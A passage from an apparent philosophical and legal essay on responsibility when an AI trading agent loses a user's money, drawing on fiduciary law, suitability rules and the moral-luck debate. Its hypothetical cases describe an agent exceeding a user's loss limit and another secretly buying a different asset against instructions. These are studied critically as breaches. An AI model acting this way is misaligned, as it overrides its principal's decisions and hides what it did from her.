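An explanation doesn't supply somebody to blame, so, as Da Silva points out, it doesn't obviously fill a gap in culpability where people feel a need for redress. If it really was fitting to blame somebody for the breach, the gap remains after the explanation. But blame may only have seemed fitting, and Köhler and colleagues' definition of a gap starts from how things seem. The user's anger may rest on a suspicion that the developer cut corners. If the explanation shows that it didn't, she has less reason to be angry, and the apparent gap may close because she was wrong to expect a culprit. Tigard goes further, arguing that without a fitting target for blame, there was never a gap to fill. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace disputes like this one to an older disagreement about how much weight a theory of responsibility should give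 to reactions such as resentment.

The explanation can do this only if it is honest and the user can check it. A careless developer has an incentive to call the breach unforeseeable. Unless the user, or somebody she trusts, can see the test results and the agent's records, she cannot tell an accident from negligence, and her suspicion remains reasonable.

The lack of anyone to pay is easier to deal with, because people can arrange payment without agreeing about blame. Matthias notes that society already spreads the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, for instance through taxes and insurance. *Closing the Responsibility Gap* proposes that when nobody seems to bear responsibility, it should fall mainly on those who had control at an earlier stage and expected to benefit personally. In case A, this rule points to the bold user, who set the limit and hoped for a $4,000 profit. In case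 C, it points more to the developer, who decided how to enforce the limit and earns money from the agent. The cautious user also hoped to benefit from the agent, but not from a gamble she had ruled out.

If the developer agreed to refund every $3,000 loss from a breach, the expected cost per trade at the two breach rates would be

$$0.02 \times 0.4 \times \$3{,}000 = \$24$$

$$0.0001 \times 0.4 \times \$3{,}000 = \$0.12$$

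If refunds cost 12 cents a trade, it would be hard to justify leaving the loss with the user. Refunds of $24 a trade would give the developer a strong reason to fix the agent, without anyone having to prove fault. Nobody can calculate the cost of a failure that has never happened, so the developer would have to guess how much to set aside for such failures. But it is better placed to guess than the cautious user, who had ruled out the gamble.

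## The view that the agent should be judged like a professional adviser

Brokers and trustees often lose other people's money, so the law already has rules about when they must repay it. Under most of these rules, liability depends on whether the adviser stayed within the mandate, meaning the authority and instructions the client gave, and whether the choice was careful and suitable for that client when the adviser made it. An adviser who meets both conditions generally owes the client nothing, however large the loss.

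Both questions are about conduct, so we can ask them about an AI agent without first deciding whether it has beliefs or could deserve resentment. They also explain why we might treat the $3,000 losses in cases A and C differently. But the rules depend on there being a person who owes the duties and can pay for breaking them.

### Staying within the mandate

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), from a summary of US law that courts often follow, describes this relationship as fiduciary, meaning the agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit. Under the duty of obedience, the agent must also act only within the authority the principal has given and follow all the principal's lawful instructions. vLex's *Agency Actions*, a guide to lawsuits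 against agents, also lists duties to take care and to disclose important information. The agent must usually take as much care as a competent agent would in similar circumstances.

Clients seldom spell out everything they want, so the law also has rules for interpreting their instructions. An agent has authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants at the time it acts. According to a section of the Restatement that Open Casebook quotes, if the agent knows what the principal means by certain words, that meaning applies. Otherwise the agent must read them as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context. If the cautious user had told her broker that the money was for a deposit on an apartment, he would struggle to argue that her 10% limit allowed him to lose 10% five times in a row.

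Under the Restatement, authority can also end before anyone withdraws it, if circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude the principal would no longer agree. If the bold user tells her broker that she has lost her job and needs the $10,000 for rent, he should probably stop buying options like R, even though she never changed her 40% limit. An AI agent that also reads her email may have the same information. It is harder to say whether it should use her private messages to reinterpret her trading instructions, and a sensible agent would ask her.

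By this standard, the agent stays within its mandate in cases A and B but not in case C. Case D is also a breach, because the duty of obedience covers all lawful instructions, including those the agent considers unwise.

### Care and suitability at the time of the choice

An adviser can follow every instruction and still do the job badly, for example by buying a security without reading its terms. The second question is therefore about how the adviser chose. It also sets the point in time from which we should judge that choice.

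Trustees, who manage property for somebody else's benefit, are judged as of the time they made the decision. The Colorado Revised Statutes' *Reviewing compliance* (1995) requires a trustee's prudence in investing to be judged by the facts and circumstances at that time, "and not by hindsight". The Rhode Island General Laws' *Reviewing compliance* (1996) uses the same words, which come from the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law for American states. The official comment printed with the Colorado statute states that "trustees are not insurers" and that the standard is ex ante, not ex post.

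This rule protects the adviser in case A. R had a 40% chance of losing $3,000, so the loss isn't evidence that anyone chose badly. In the lucky version of case C, the rule also prevents a broker who gambled with the cautious user's money from citing the $4,000 profit as proof of good judgment. The rule partly guards against outcome bias, the tendency to rate a decision by its result.

An adviser judged without hindsight can still be at fault for what he believed. Professional rules are stricter on this point than Beckers's definition of responsibility, which relies on the agent's own probabilities. FINRA's *2111. Suitability* requires a broker to have a reasonable basis for a recommendation. Recommending a security without understanding its risks and rewards is itself a violation. If a human broker misread R's possible loss of 30% as 3% and sincerely believed R was safe, we would still ask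 how he came to misread it and whether a competent broker would have checked.

The same rule sets three tests. The broker must reasonably believe that the recommendation suits at least some investors, that it suits this customer, and that a series of recommendations is not excessive when taken together. For the second test, the broker needs the customer's investment profile, which includes her risk tolerance, age, finances, experience and how soon she will need the money. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulation best interest* contains similar tests and now replaces FINRA's rule for brokers' recommendations to retail customers. It requires brokers to act in the customer's best interest "at the time the recommendation is made". The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* on care obligations includes risk tolerance in the profile for investment advisers as well as brokers.

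R would pass the first test, because some bold investors can reasonably want it, but would fail the second for the cautious user. The third test matters even for the bold user. Suppose the agent puts her whole account into R and then puts whatever is left into a second gamble with the same terms. If the results are independent, the chance of losing both times is

$$0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$$

and she would then have

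$$\$10{,}000 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 = \$4{,}900$$

That is a loss of 51%, although neither trade alone could lose more than 30%. An adviser who assessed each trade separately would miss a 16% chance of losing more than her 40% limit.

Under Article 25 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, firms that give advice or manage portfolios must make recommendations that fit both the client's risk tolerance and her ability to bear losses. A stated risk tolerance is therefore not enough on its own. In case A, R may be suitable if the $10,000 is a small part of the bold user's savings, but it may be unsuitable if she needs the money for rent, even though she said she would accept a loss of up to 40%.

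So following instructions is not a complete defense for a professional. A broker who carries out an order is less responsible than one who decides which investment is right for the client, and an AI agent often does both. The bold user gave an instruction about risk, but the agent found R, estimated its odds and decided to buy it, which looks much more like managing a portfolio than carrying out an order.

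### What an adviser owes after an unauthorized gamble

If there is no breach, the client bears the loss. The Utah Code's *Damages in absence of breach* (2026) states this for trustees. *Surcharging the Fiduciary*, an article by two law professors at the University of Cincinnati, sums up the traditional rule for when there is a breach: "That which the trustee loses by such breach he loses for himself". Any gain belongs to the trust.

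Not every adviser is a trustee, and the details differ between states, but the rule for ordinary agents can be similar. Under the Louisiana Civil Code's *Liability for acts beyond authority; ratification* (1997), a person who exceeds his authority is answerable to the principal for the resulting loss. The trustee rules are more detailed, so they better show what the user in each case could claim if the same standard applied to her AI agent.

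Under the Utah Code's *Damages for breach of trust* (2025), a trustee who commits a breach owes either the amount needed to restore the property to the value it would have had without the breach or the profit the trustee made from the breach, whichever is greater. In the unlucky version of case C, the cautious user has $7,000 left. If the agent would otherwise have bought S and S paid $10,300, restoring her position costs $3,300. If S paid $9,000, it costs $2,000.

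This calculation uses hindsight, but only to set the size of the repayment, which depends on how R and the investment the client should have had performed afterwards. Whether the adviser broke the rules depends on what was known at the time. The $3,235 that strict answerability seemed to support in case C is the average of these two amounts, weighted by S's odds. That average would be a sensible estimate if nobody could find out how S had done, but anyone can look up the price of most investments.

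In the lucky version, there is no loss to restore, and the cautious user keeps the $4,000 gain. But suppose the developer charges 20% of profits and has collected $800. That fee is a profit from the breach, so under the Utah rule the developer would have to hand it over. The user would then have $14,000.

Case D is less straightforward because the bold user made a small profit. California Probate Code section 16440 lets a court charge a trustee with profit that the trust would have made without the breach. If S paid $10,300 and R would have paid $14,000, the charge could be $3,700. A court wouldn't have to award it, since the statute requires courts to choose a measure appropriate to the circumstances. If R would have paid only $7,000, the agent's disobedience saved her $3,300 and she has no lost profit to claim.

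The table assumes that the agent assessed the odds carefully and that the option it was told to choose suited the user.

| Case | Within the mandate? | What the trustee rules would give the user |
|---|---|---|
| A: R pays $7,000 | Yes | Nothing for the $3,000 loss |
| B: S pays $9,000 | Yes | Nothing for the $1,000 loss |
| C: R pays $7,000 | No | $3,300 if S would have paid $10,300, or $2,000 if S would have paid $9,000 |
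| C: R pays $14,000 | No | The whole gain, and any fee earned on it |
| D: S pays $10,300, R would have paid $14,000 | No | Up to $3,700 in lost profit |

An adviser who commits several breaches may want to offset the losses with the gains. *Balancing losses against gains*, in the Louisiana Revised Statutes, forbids this when the breaches are distinct, and the California case *Uzyel v. Kadisha* applies the same test. Suppose an agent puts $10,000 of the cautious user's money into R on Monday and gains $4,000, then loses $3,000 on a similar $10,000 gamble on Tuesday. If she would otherwise have kept the money in cash and the breaches are distinct, she keeps the $4,000 and can claim the $3,000. If they count as one breach, she has a net gain of $1,000 and can claim nothing.

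Software makes it harder to tell whether there was one breach or two. In *Ramsey v. Boatmen's First Nat. Bank*, a bank acting as co-trustee argued that its losses came from a single policy, not separate acts, so that it could deduct its gains from them. A developer might make the same argument about Monday's and Tuesday's trades, because one flaw in the agent caused both. But the agent made a new decision each day, with the limit in its instructions both times. Treating one flaw as one breach would also reward a developer for leaving the flaw in place, since later gains could offset earlier losses.

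The argument doesn't help the developer when the gains and losses fall on different customers. If 1,000 cautious users each make one trade and the agent breaches 2% of the time, about 12 of them will gain $4,000 each and eight will lose $3,000 each. Together they are $24,000 ahead, but the gains belong to the users who made them, so the developer still has to repay the eight who lost money.

There is a good reason for this apparently harsh rule. R is worth $965 more than S on average, so an adviser who could pool the results of many unauthorized gambles would expect to come out ahead and owe nothing. Without pooling, each such gamble carries an expected bill of

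$$0.4 \times \$3{,}235 = \$1{,}294$$

and no share of the gains to pay it with. A developer facing this bill has no financial reason to let its agent ignore loss limits, even if it sincerely believes that its users are too cautious.

Clients can give up some of this protection by ratifying, or approving afterward, what the adviser did. In Louisiana, a principal who ratifies an unauthorized act becomes liable to the agent for losses the agent suffers because of it. Ratification could also weaken the principal's own claim against the agent. Suppose the agent buys R without authority, then tells the cautious user before the result is known, and she decides to keep it because the odds look good. She would find it hard to complain later that she had never wanted the gamble. But if the agent sends a vague notice that she doesn't understand, her silence is poor evidence that she chose to keep R.

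The law can also be lenient towards advisers who make honest mistakes. In California, a court may wholly or partly excuse a trustee who acted reasonably and in good faith, if that would be fair. A developer whose well-tested agent misread an exchange's new price format might have a case for similar leniency. If the developer were excused, the cautious user would bear some or all of the loss, so professional standards don't guarantee that someone else will pay when an agent exceeds its mandate.

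### Warning, refusing and withdrawing

A professional who thinks the bold user's instruction is foolish can warn her, refuse to make the trade or stop acting for her, all of which are better than disobeying her. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that a financial adviser can't prevent a client from putting all her savings into cryptocurrency, but doesn't have to help her do it. Doctors likewise may decline to perform a risky operation that a patient wants.

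A firm's duties to its client depend on the service it provides. Under Article 25 of MiFID II, a firm that isn't giving advice or managing a portfolio must generally check whether the client has the knowledge and experience for the product she wants, and warn her if the product seems inappropriate. The UK version of the detailed rules, *Assessment of suitability and appropriateness*, requires firms to record the warning, whether the client asked to go ahead anyway and whether the firm agreed. But a firm that is advising or managing a portfolio must not recommend or decide on a trade if nothing available is suitable for the client.

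If the bold user picks R herself, a firm that merely carries out her order can often warn her and proceed. But if she asks the firm to choose investments for her and R risks more than she can afford to lose, a warning doesn't make R suitable.

An adviser can also resign. Under the Restatement, an agent's authority ends when the agent renounces it, even if the two had agreed otherwise, and this takes effect once the principal has notice. The adviser may still face a claim for breach of contract, but the client knows she has to find somebody else or act for herself.

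All three options let the client decide, but the agent in case D does not. If it had told the bold user, "I won't buy R because it could lose $3,000, but I can buy S," she could have accepted S, explained that she could afford the loss, or bought R through another broker. Instead, the agent bought S without telling her, and she found out only after R had paid $14,000.

An AI agent can send a clear warning in a second, so it lacks the excuse a busy human adviser might have for not calling a client about every doubtful trade. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that after a bad result, an agent could tell the user how likely that result was and ask whether she still wants decisions of that kind. That would help with her next trade, but under the professional model the agent should have that conversation before the first trade.

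An agent can warn or refuse too readily. If it warns a user about everything, she will soon stop reading the warnings. Refusing to continue can also harm her once a trade is under way. If the agent withdraws while holding a falling investment, her loss may grow before she sees the message. A human professional would normally give notice and help with the handover, and a developer can plan for this by asking users in advance what the agent should do with open positions.

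### Who would hold the duty

The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between one "person" and another, each of whom agrees to it. An AI agent is not a legal person, so in law it is not an agent and can't owe the cautious user obedience. It also owns nothing, so it can't pay her $3,300. If the professional standard applies to its conduct, some person or company has to owe the duty on its behalf.

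The obvious candidate for the adviser's role is the company that offers to manage the user's money. It would be the user's agent in the legal sense, and the AI would be its means of doing the work. Agency law already covers a similar arrangement, in which an agent who is allowed to appoint a subagent remains responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Software can't be an agent or a subagent, because both have to be persons, but a firm that gives a task to software seems to have at least as much reason to answer for it as one that gives the task to an employee.

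The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin develop this idea in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Some legal rules make liability depend on what a person intended, and current AI programs don't have intentions as people do, so companies might escape liability by handing work over to the programs. Ayres and Balkin propose holding the people and companies behind a program to objective standards, such as reasonableness. They argue that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI.

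This fits the two professional questions well, because neither depends much on intention. A human broker who buys R despite the cautious user's limit has exceeded his mandate, whether he forgot the limit or ignored it on purpose. His reason affects how angry she should be and perhaps whether a court would excuse him, but the breach and her $3,000 loss are the same.

Objective standards still need a benchmark. If developers only have to match other AI agents, a whole industry could treat a 2% breach rate as normal. Comparing the agent with a competent human broker avoids that problem for loss limits, which a careful person can follow almost without exception. The comparison works less well where the agent's abilities differ from a human's. No human could watch thousands of prices at once, so a standard based on human brokers might be too low for an agent whose developer advertises that ability.

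Companies might still argue that the agent acted on its own. Employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, and the Restatement excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. A broker who takes money from a client's account to pay his gambling debts may fall outside that scope. This exclusion probably wouldn't help the developer in case C, because the agent had no private business. It traded badly, but it was trading for the user, as the developer had designed it to do.

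Clatterbuck and colleagues report that in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's related argument that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot that had promised a customer a refund. The tribunal thought it should have been obvious to Air Canada that it was responsible for everything on its website. A Chevrolet dealership, however, did not have to sell a new car for $1 after a user manipulated its chatbot into offering him that price. Unlike the Air Canada customer, who had believed an ordinary statement about a refund, this user had set out to produce an offer that no dealer would make.

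*Moffatt* is good evidence that a company can't simply blame its software, but it doesn't establish that a developer owes users the duties of an adviser. Air Canada's chatbot spoke for Air Canada, whereas the trading agent in case C acted for the user, so a rule that makes people answer for software that represents them could count against her. If her agent orders R from a seller who has every reason to think she authorized the order, the seller may be entitled to hold her to it. Her claim against the developer needs another basis, such as a promise to respect her limit or a duty to take care in building the agent.

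The relationship between the user and the developer also has practical problems that agency law doesn't solve. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt uses agency law and the economics of principals and agents to explain them. An agent knows things its principal doesn't, has discretion and may not act in the principal's interest. People usually respond by rewarding good work, monitoring the agent and enforcing penalties. Kolt thinks these methods may not work well for AI agents that act very quickly, on a large scale and in ways that are hard to interpret. A human broker may keep to a limit because he fears losing his license. The threat of a penalty can have the same effect on an AI agent only if it leads the company to design the agent better.

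### Loyalty and the developer's interests

The analogy can hold for loyalty even if an AI agent doesn't care about the user. A client needs her broker not to put other interests ahead of hers, and he can meet that need without being fond of her. For an AI agent, the most worrying competing interests are those of the company that makes it.

The developer might earn a fee on each trade and train the agent in a way that encourages frequent trading, or the seller of R might pay the developer a commission. For human brokers, the US Code of Federal Regulations already requires firms to disclose or eliminate conflicts of interest in their recommendations, and to eliminate sales contests and bonuses tied to selling particular securities within a limited period. Training an agent to favor the developer's own fund would be much like giving a salesperson a bonus for selling it, but even harder for the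 customer to detect.

The court in *Uzyel v. Kadisha* held that a trustee can be liable for a breach of loyalty even if prudent investing would have required the same act. By this standard, an agent that recommends S because its developer gets a commission fails the cautious user, even though S is the right choice for her. The developer may have to give up the commission.

She could agree to the arrangement, but the Restatement sets conditions for her consent. The agent must act in good faith, disclose the important facts and otherwise deal fairly with her. Her consent must also concern a specific transaction, or a type of transaction she could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. A statement in the terms of service that the company "may have commercial relationships" would probably not meet these conditions, because she wouldn't learn from it that the company earns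 more when she buys S.

*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) turns these duties into a design procedure. The designer should understand the context the system will work in, identify the system's principals and assess their best interests. The system must then serve those interests loyally and with care suited to the context. The procedure is meant for auditing systems as well as building them, so a reviewer could use it to look for where the developer's commission affects the agent's choices.

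The step about best interests raises the problem of obedience again. The bold user may insist that R is in her best interest because she wants the highest expected return, but a designer who thinks she would be better off with S could build a loyal, careful agent that disobeys her. The professional rules suggest that the agent can use its assessment of her interests to warn her or to refuse to buy R, but that it shouldn't secretly buy something else.

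### When the law treats no one as the adviser

Financial rules are clearest when a regulated firm uses AI to provide its own service. Under the UK version of the MiFID II rules, the firm must assess suitability, and using an automated system to make a recommendation or a decision to trade does not reduce that duty. Brokers also can't disclaim their responsibilities under FINRA's suitability rule. So if a firm's AI recommends R to the cautious user and the rule applies, a clause making her responsible for the agent's actions wouldn't release the firm from its suitability duty.

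The position is less clear when a Robinhood customer connects another company's assistant to her account. The broker may treat the assistant's orders as her own, and the assistant's maker may say that it only supplies information or software. Robinhood would then look like a firm carrying out orders, and the assistant's maker like a publisher or toolmaker. Neither would have agreed to manage her money, although together they do much of what a portfolio manager does.

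Under MiFID II, a firm that only carries out a client's orders need not check whether common shares, bonds and other simple products are appropriate for her, if she asked for the service and the firm clearly told her that she won't have this protection. This exception makes sense when the client chooses her own shares, but it makes much less sense when an AI agent chooses them, because the warning is meant for someone who is making the judgment herself.

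In 2026, the regulator FINRA warned brokers about agents that exceed their users' authority. But the warning doesn't establish whether an outside AI company is an adviser, or who must repay the cautious user.

One response would be to treat any company as an adviser if its agent chooses investments for retail customers, whatever the terms of service call it. This would match what the user relies on and stop companies from avoiding the rules by dividing the work between them. But assessing each user's finances takes time and requires personal information, which may be excessive for somebody like Jake Nesler, who was experimenting with $30. Developers might also offer only very cautious agents, since refusing to buy R is safer for them than a dispute about whether R was suitable.

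A narrower duty would avoid most of these drawbacks. A company must take reasonable care not to injure people it can foresee its product affecting, even if it isn't their adviser, a principle that Clatterbuck and colleagues trace to the British case *Donoghue v Stevenson*. If the company invites users to set a loss limit, it can also owe them a specific duty to enforce it. The cautious user could then claim her $3,300 in case C because she told the agent not to risk more than 10% and the developer accepted the instruction. The developer wouldn't need to know her age, salary or retirement plans.

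## Whether a bad result makes a decision more blameworthy

In case C, the agent breaks the cautious user's 10% limit by buying R. If R pays $7,000, she has lost $3,000 and will probably be furious. If R pays $14,000, she may feel uneasy, but she is $4,000 richer and might not complain. Either way, the agent made the same choice on the same information, and it had no control over which result she got.

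Under professional rules, the result affects how much an adviser must repay but not whether he broke a duty. The law may make this distinction for practical reasons, so we can still ask whether anyone is morally more to blame when R loses. Since it is doubtful that an AI agent can be to blame, we can instead compare two human brokers who each buy R against a cautious client's instructions. One client ends up with $7,000 and the other with $14,000. Our conclusion about the brokers should also apply to two developers who each knowingly release an agent that breaks loss limits.

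### The control principle

Many people would say that the two brokers are equally to blame because they differ only in luck. This judgment relies on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls the Control Principle, the idea that we can judge people morally only to the extent that what we judge them for depends on factors under their control. It follows that we shouldn't judge two people differently if the only differences between them are due to factors beyond their control. The principle fits many everyday reactions. For example, if a woman steps on your toes and you learn that somebody pushed her, you stop blaming her.

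We blame murderers more than people who only attempt murder, even if the intended victim survived because he happened to trip as the bullet arrived. If we are right to do this, then moral luck exists, meaning that factors beyond people's control can affect how we should judge them.

In *Moral Luck*, Nagel (1979) distinguished four kinds of moral luck. Resultant luck is luck in how things turn out, such as whether R pays. Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations a person faces, such as whether an option like R is available on the day a broker is tempted to ignore his instructions. Constitutive luck is luck in the kind of person one is, such as having an impulsive temperament. Causal luck is luck in how earlier events determine what a person does, which is the problem of free will.

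The four kinds are hard to treat differently. If we ignore R's result because the broker didn't control it, it seems that to be consistent we must also ignore his temperament and opportunities, which leaves almost nothing to judge. Nagel concluded that the problem has no satisfactory solution. Anyone who wants to discount results but still blame people for their choices has to explain why we shouldn't discount temperament and opportunities too.

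### The lorry driver's regret

Bernard Williams, who introduced the phrase "moral luck", gave the example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams called agent-regret, which a passenger in the same cab won't. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, describes it as distress about the bad consequences of acts for which we are causally but not morally responsible. The driver thinks about how much better it would have been if he had acted otherwise, and he may want to do something for the child's family. His friends will rightly try to console him, but they would think less of him if he needed no consoling.

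Agent-regret doesn't by itself show that results affect blame. Nagel points out that a driver who kills a child through no fault of his own will feel terrible but has nothing to reproach himself for. The case involves moral luck only if the driver was at least slightly at fault, for instance because he hadn't had his brakes checked recently. He would then blame himself for the death, whereas if no child had run out, he would have blamed himself only slightly for neglecting the brakes.

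The bold user in case A is closer to the faultless driver. She knew the odds, chose a fair gamble with her own money and lost $3,000. She may well think "if only I had set a lower limit", and nobody else can have that thought in quite the same way. But she would be wrong to conclude that the limit was foolish, because if it was reasonable on Monday, R's result on Tuesday can't have changed that.

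In *The Case Against Moral Luck*, Enoch and Marmor suspect that much of this regret comes from doubt about whether one could have acted better. They imagine a person who can save 100 people from death only by pulling the right one of two handles. The other handle does nothing, she can pull only one, and she has no idea which is which. She guesses wrong. Enoch and Marmor think it would be irrational for her to reproach herself, because she could not have known or done anything more. A real driver, however, can always wonder whether he might have braked sooner. The bold user may similarly wonder whether she read the warnings properly, and if she skipped them, her regret is about a possible fault of her own.

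### Blame for more things and more blame

One way to reject resultant luck, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Michael Zimmerman, is to distinguish the scope of a person's responsibility from its degree. Scope is how many things she is responsible for, and degree is how responsible or blameworthy she is. The unlucky broker is to blame for breaking the limit and for losing the client's $3,000, while the lucky broker is to blame only for breaking the limit. On Zimmerman's view, the unlucky broker is to blame for more things but is not more blameworthy.

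This explains much of what seems right about judging by results. Only the unlucky client can complain that the broker lost their money, but it doesn't follow that this broker behaved worse than the lucky client's.

Zimmerman goes much further and thinks a person can be as blameworthy as a wrongdoer because of what she would freely have done, even if luck kept her from doing anything. On this view, a broker who would have bought R but was at home with the flu is as much to blame as one who bought it, although he is not to blame for anything.

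In *Accepting Moral Luck*, Hartman uses a gambling example to argue against blaming people for what they would have done in other circumstances. Charles enjoys a bet but has never been reckless. He still has his job, but if he lost it, he would go to the nearest casino and lose his life savings. His wife Jan somehow learns this and blames him. Charles would be bewildered, because he hasn't done or intended anything she could be protesting against. Hartman takes this as evidence that Charles isn't blameworthy.

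A developer can run a copy of an AI agent in a simulated market and find out that it would buy a risky asset if the asset came up. It would be silly to resent the agent for trades it hasn't made. But the test changes the developer's moral position, because releasing the agent unchanged would now be a choice made with that knowledge.

Enoch and Marmor's main argument doesn't depend on Zimmerman's more extreme claim. They compare Arnold and Brian, who each drive home drunk and run a red light. Arnold meets nobody, while Brian hits and kills a pedestrian. Brian has obviously done something worse in the sense that his drive was a worse event. But an event can be worse without anyone being more to blame, as when an earthquake kills thousands instead of nobody. The dispute is over whether Brian is more blameworthy, and calling his drive "a killing" doesn't show that he is. If his victim had been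 about to discover a cure for AIDS, his drive would also have prevented the cure, but we wouldn't hold him morally responsible for millions of deaths.

They argue that what Brian is responsible for depends on what he could have foreseen. Someone who drives drunk might kill a pedestrian, and Arnold knew that as well as Brian did. The brokers are in the same position, since each exposed a client to a 40% chance of losing $3,000 after she had refused that risk.

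Enoch and Marmor then separate blameworthiness from what they call blame-related reactions, such as punishment, anger and public condemnation. Blameworthiness is only one reason for such reactions. A court might punish Brian more than Arnold to deter others, or because the crash is evidence of how recklessly he drove. The unlucky client can be angrier than the lucky one, and more determined to complain, without misjudging what either broker deserves.

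They apply a similar distinction to money, with an example very close to case A. Someone who loses money on a sound investment isn't to blame, but it doesn't follow that she should get her money back as if the investment had succeeded. Who should bear the cost of a risky activity is a question of fair distribution, and people may have good reasons to let the investor bear it.

Enoch and Marmor assume that the control principle is sound and ask whether anyone has given a strong enough reason to abandon it. Their distinctions explain away many apparent examples of moral luck, but won't convince someone who draws all of them and still thinks Brian deserves more blame.

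Defenders of resultant moral luck hold that causing a bad result increases a person's moral responsibility. Philosophers have usually asked only whether something is a cause, but several now think that causation comes in degrees. In *Against Resultant Moral Luck*, Demirtas (2022) argues that this creates a different problem for the defenders' view.

Suppose both brokers' clients lose $3,000 on R, the first because of an ordinary dip in the market and the second only because a bank also failed that morning. On some ways of measuring causation, the second broker contributed less to his client's loss. If causing a loss adds to blame, contributing less should presumably add less, so the failure of a bank he had never heard of would make him less blameworthy than the first broker. A defender of resultant luck could reply that blame depends only on whether a broker caused the loss, but would then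 need to explain why the degree of his contribution doesn't matter.

### Why results might matter after all

Nagel bases his case for moral luck on how we judge people. In one example, someone carelessly leaves a baby in the bath with the water running. As she rushes upstairs, she knows that if the baby has drowned, she has done something awful, and if it hasn't, she has merely been careless. She can give both verdicts in advance, so Nagel thinks they are genuine moral judgments and not just expressions of how upset she will be.

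The unlucky broker could do the same while waiting for R's result, saying, "If it pays $7,000, I've lost her deposit. If it pays $14,000, I've got away with it." But people say they have got away with something when they think they are guilty whatever the result. His two verdicts differ in how much damage he will have done and how much trouble he will be in, and Enoch and Marmor could accept both differences.

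Nagel also denies that a person deciding under uncertainty can always choose so that reproach would be inappropriate however things turn out. In one of his examples, if the American Revolution had failed and led to worse repression, its leaders would have had to blame themselves for helping to bring that on their compatriots, however noble the attempt. These leaders were gambling with the lives of other people, many of whom had not agreed to it. Nagel's examples are much less relevant to the bold user in case A, who was risking her own $10,000, than they would be if she had risked her children's school fees.

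For ordinary negligence, Nagel suggests that we seem to multiply the degree of fault by the seriousness of the outcome. The bold user then gets no blame whether R pays $14,000 or $7,000, because the user's fault is zero. But the lucky broker would also get no blame, because his gamble caused no loss. The formula gives a sensible answer for him only if we count breaking the client's limit as a bad outcome in itself, and that part of the outcome is the same for both brokers.

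Nagel compares holding people to account for their luck with strict liability, meaning liability without fault, and says it seems irrational as a moral position. He claims that we find the practice irrational when we reflect on it but go back to it as soon as we stop. Experiments on outcome and blame suggest that the practice is less uniform than he assumed.

Hartman tries to defend resultant luck without relying on the reactions in dispute. He imagines three assassins who each plan to kill someone. Sneezy has a sneezing fit and can't fire. Off-Target fires, but a bird flies into the bullet's path. Bullseye fires and kills her target. Many philosophers accept circumstantial luck and so would agree that Off-Target is more to blame than Sneezy, even though the only difference between them is an allergy. Hartman argues that the bird is similar enough to the allergy to give us good reason to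 think it can affect blame too, which would make Bullseye more to blame than Off-Target.

We can add a third broker who decided to buy R, but the exchange went down before he could. If the outage makes him less to blame than the lucky broker, why can't a fall in R's price make the unlucky broker more to blame?

One reply is that the lucky and unlucky brokers did exactly the same thing, while the third broker did not. Hartman anticipates this reply and objects that it assumes what it needs to prove, unless we have an independent reason to think that blame depends only on what people freely do. Demirtas (2025) defends the reply in *Drawing a Line*, holding that other kinds of luck can affect what makes a person morally responsible, but the results of an action cannot. Demirtas describes rejecting resultant luck while accepting that there may be other kinds as the most popular position in the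 debate.

It fits the brokers well. Until the third broker places the order, he might still think of the client's deposit and stop, but the outage prevents him from making that last decision. Once the other two have bought R, they have finished deciding, and the later price can't change how they used their control. Even if Hartman stipulated that the third broker would certainly have gone ahead, that broker still never made the final decision to buy, as the other two did.

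Hartman also has to explain why so many people think the two brokers are equally to blame. Building on work by the philosopher John Greco, he distinguishes a person's moral record, which is what she is to blame or praise for, from her moral worth, which is whether she is a good or bad person. In his view, the brokers are equally bad people, as far as this episode goes, but the unlucky one has a worse record. He thinks people confuse record with worth and so wrongly conclude that the brokers are equally blameworthy.

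Zimmerman and Hartman agree that the unlucky broker is to blame for more things than the lucky one, and that the price of R doesn't make either broker a worse person. They disagree about whether being to blame for more things means deserving more blame. A client choosing between the two brokers doesn't need to settle this, because both are equally likely to ignore her instructions.

### Accepting more than others can demand

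It is still unsettling when a broker loses a client's deposit and feels no worse than his lucky colleague. Wolf (2001), in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, takes this reaction seriously but doesn't accept that results affect blame. She describes two truck drivers who both put off having their brakes checked, which makes an accident 10% more likely. One kills a child, has nightmares and can't drive for weeks. The other gets home safely, reads about the accident the next morning, has his brakes fixed and drives without difficulty that same day.

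If the two drivers are equally to blame, as what she calls the rationalist position implies, it seems they should blame themselves equally. But we would be appalled if the first driver reacted as calmly as the second, and we would worry about the second driver's mental health if he had the first's nightmares. Having both feel moderately bad doesn't seem right for either.

Wolf's solution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, is a "nameless virtue" of taking responsibility for one's actions and their consequences. Like generosity, it involves a willingness to give more than justice requires. The first driver should accept a connection to the child's death that goes beyond his fault, though other people can't insist that he deserves more blame than the second driver.

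Some critics think this concedes too much. Michael Moore argues that once we accept that the first driver should blame himself more, we have no good reason left to deny moral luck. One possible reply draws on Wolf's description of the driver's friends, who try to console him by pointing out how small his fault was and how large a part luck played. If he really deserved more blame, they would be misleading him. Darren Domsky objects that we not only want the first driver to feel worse but also judge him more blameworthy. Many people may judge this way, but that leaves open whether they are right.

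The bold user in case A could show the virtue by accepting the $3,000 loss as the result of her own decision instead of looking for someone else to pay.

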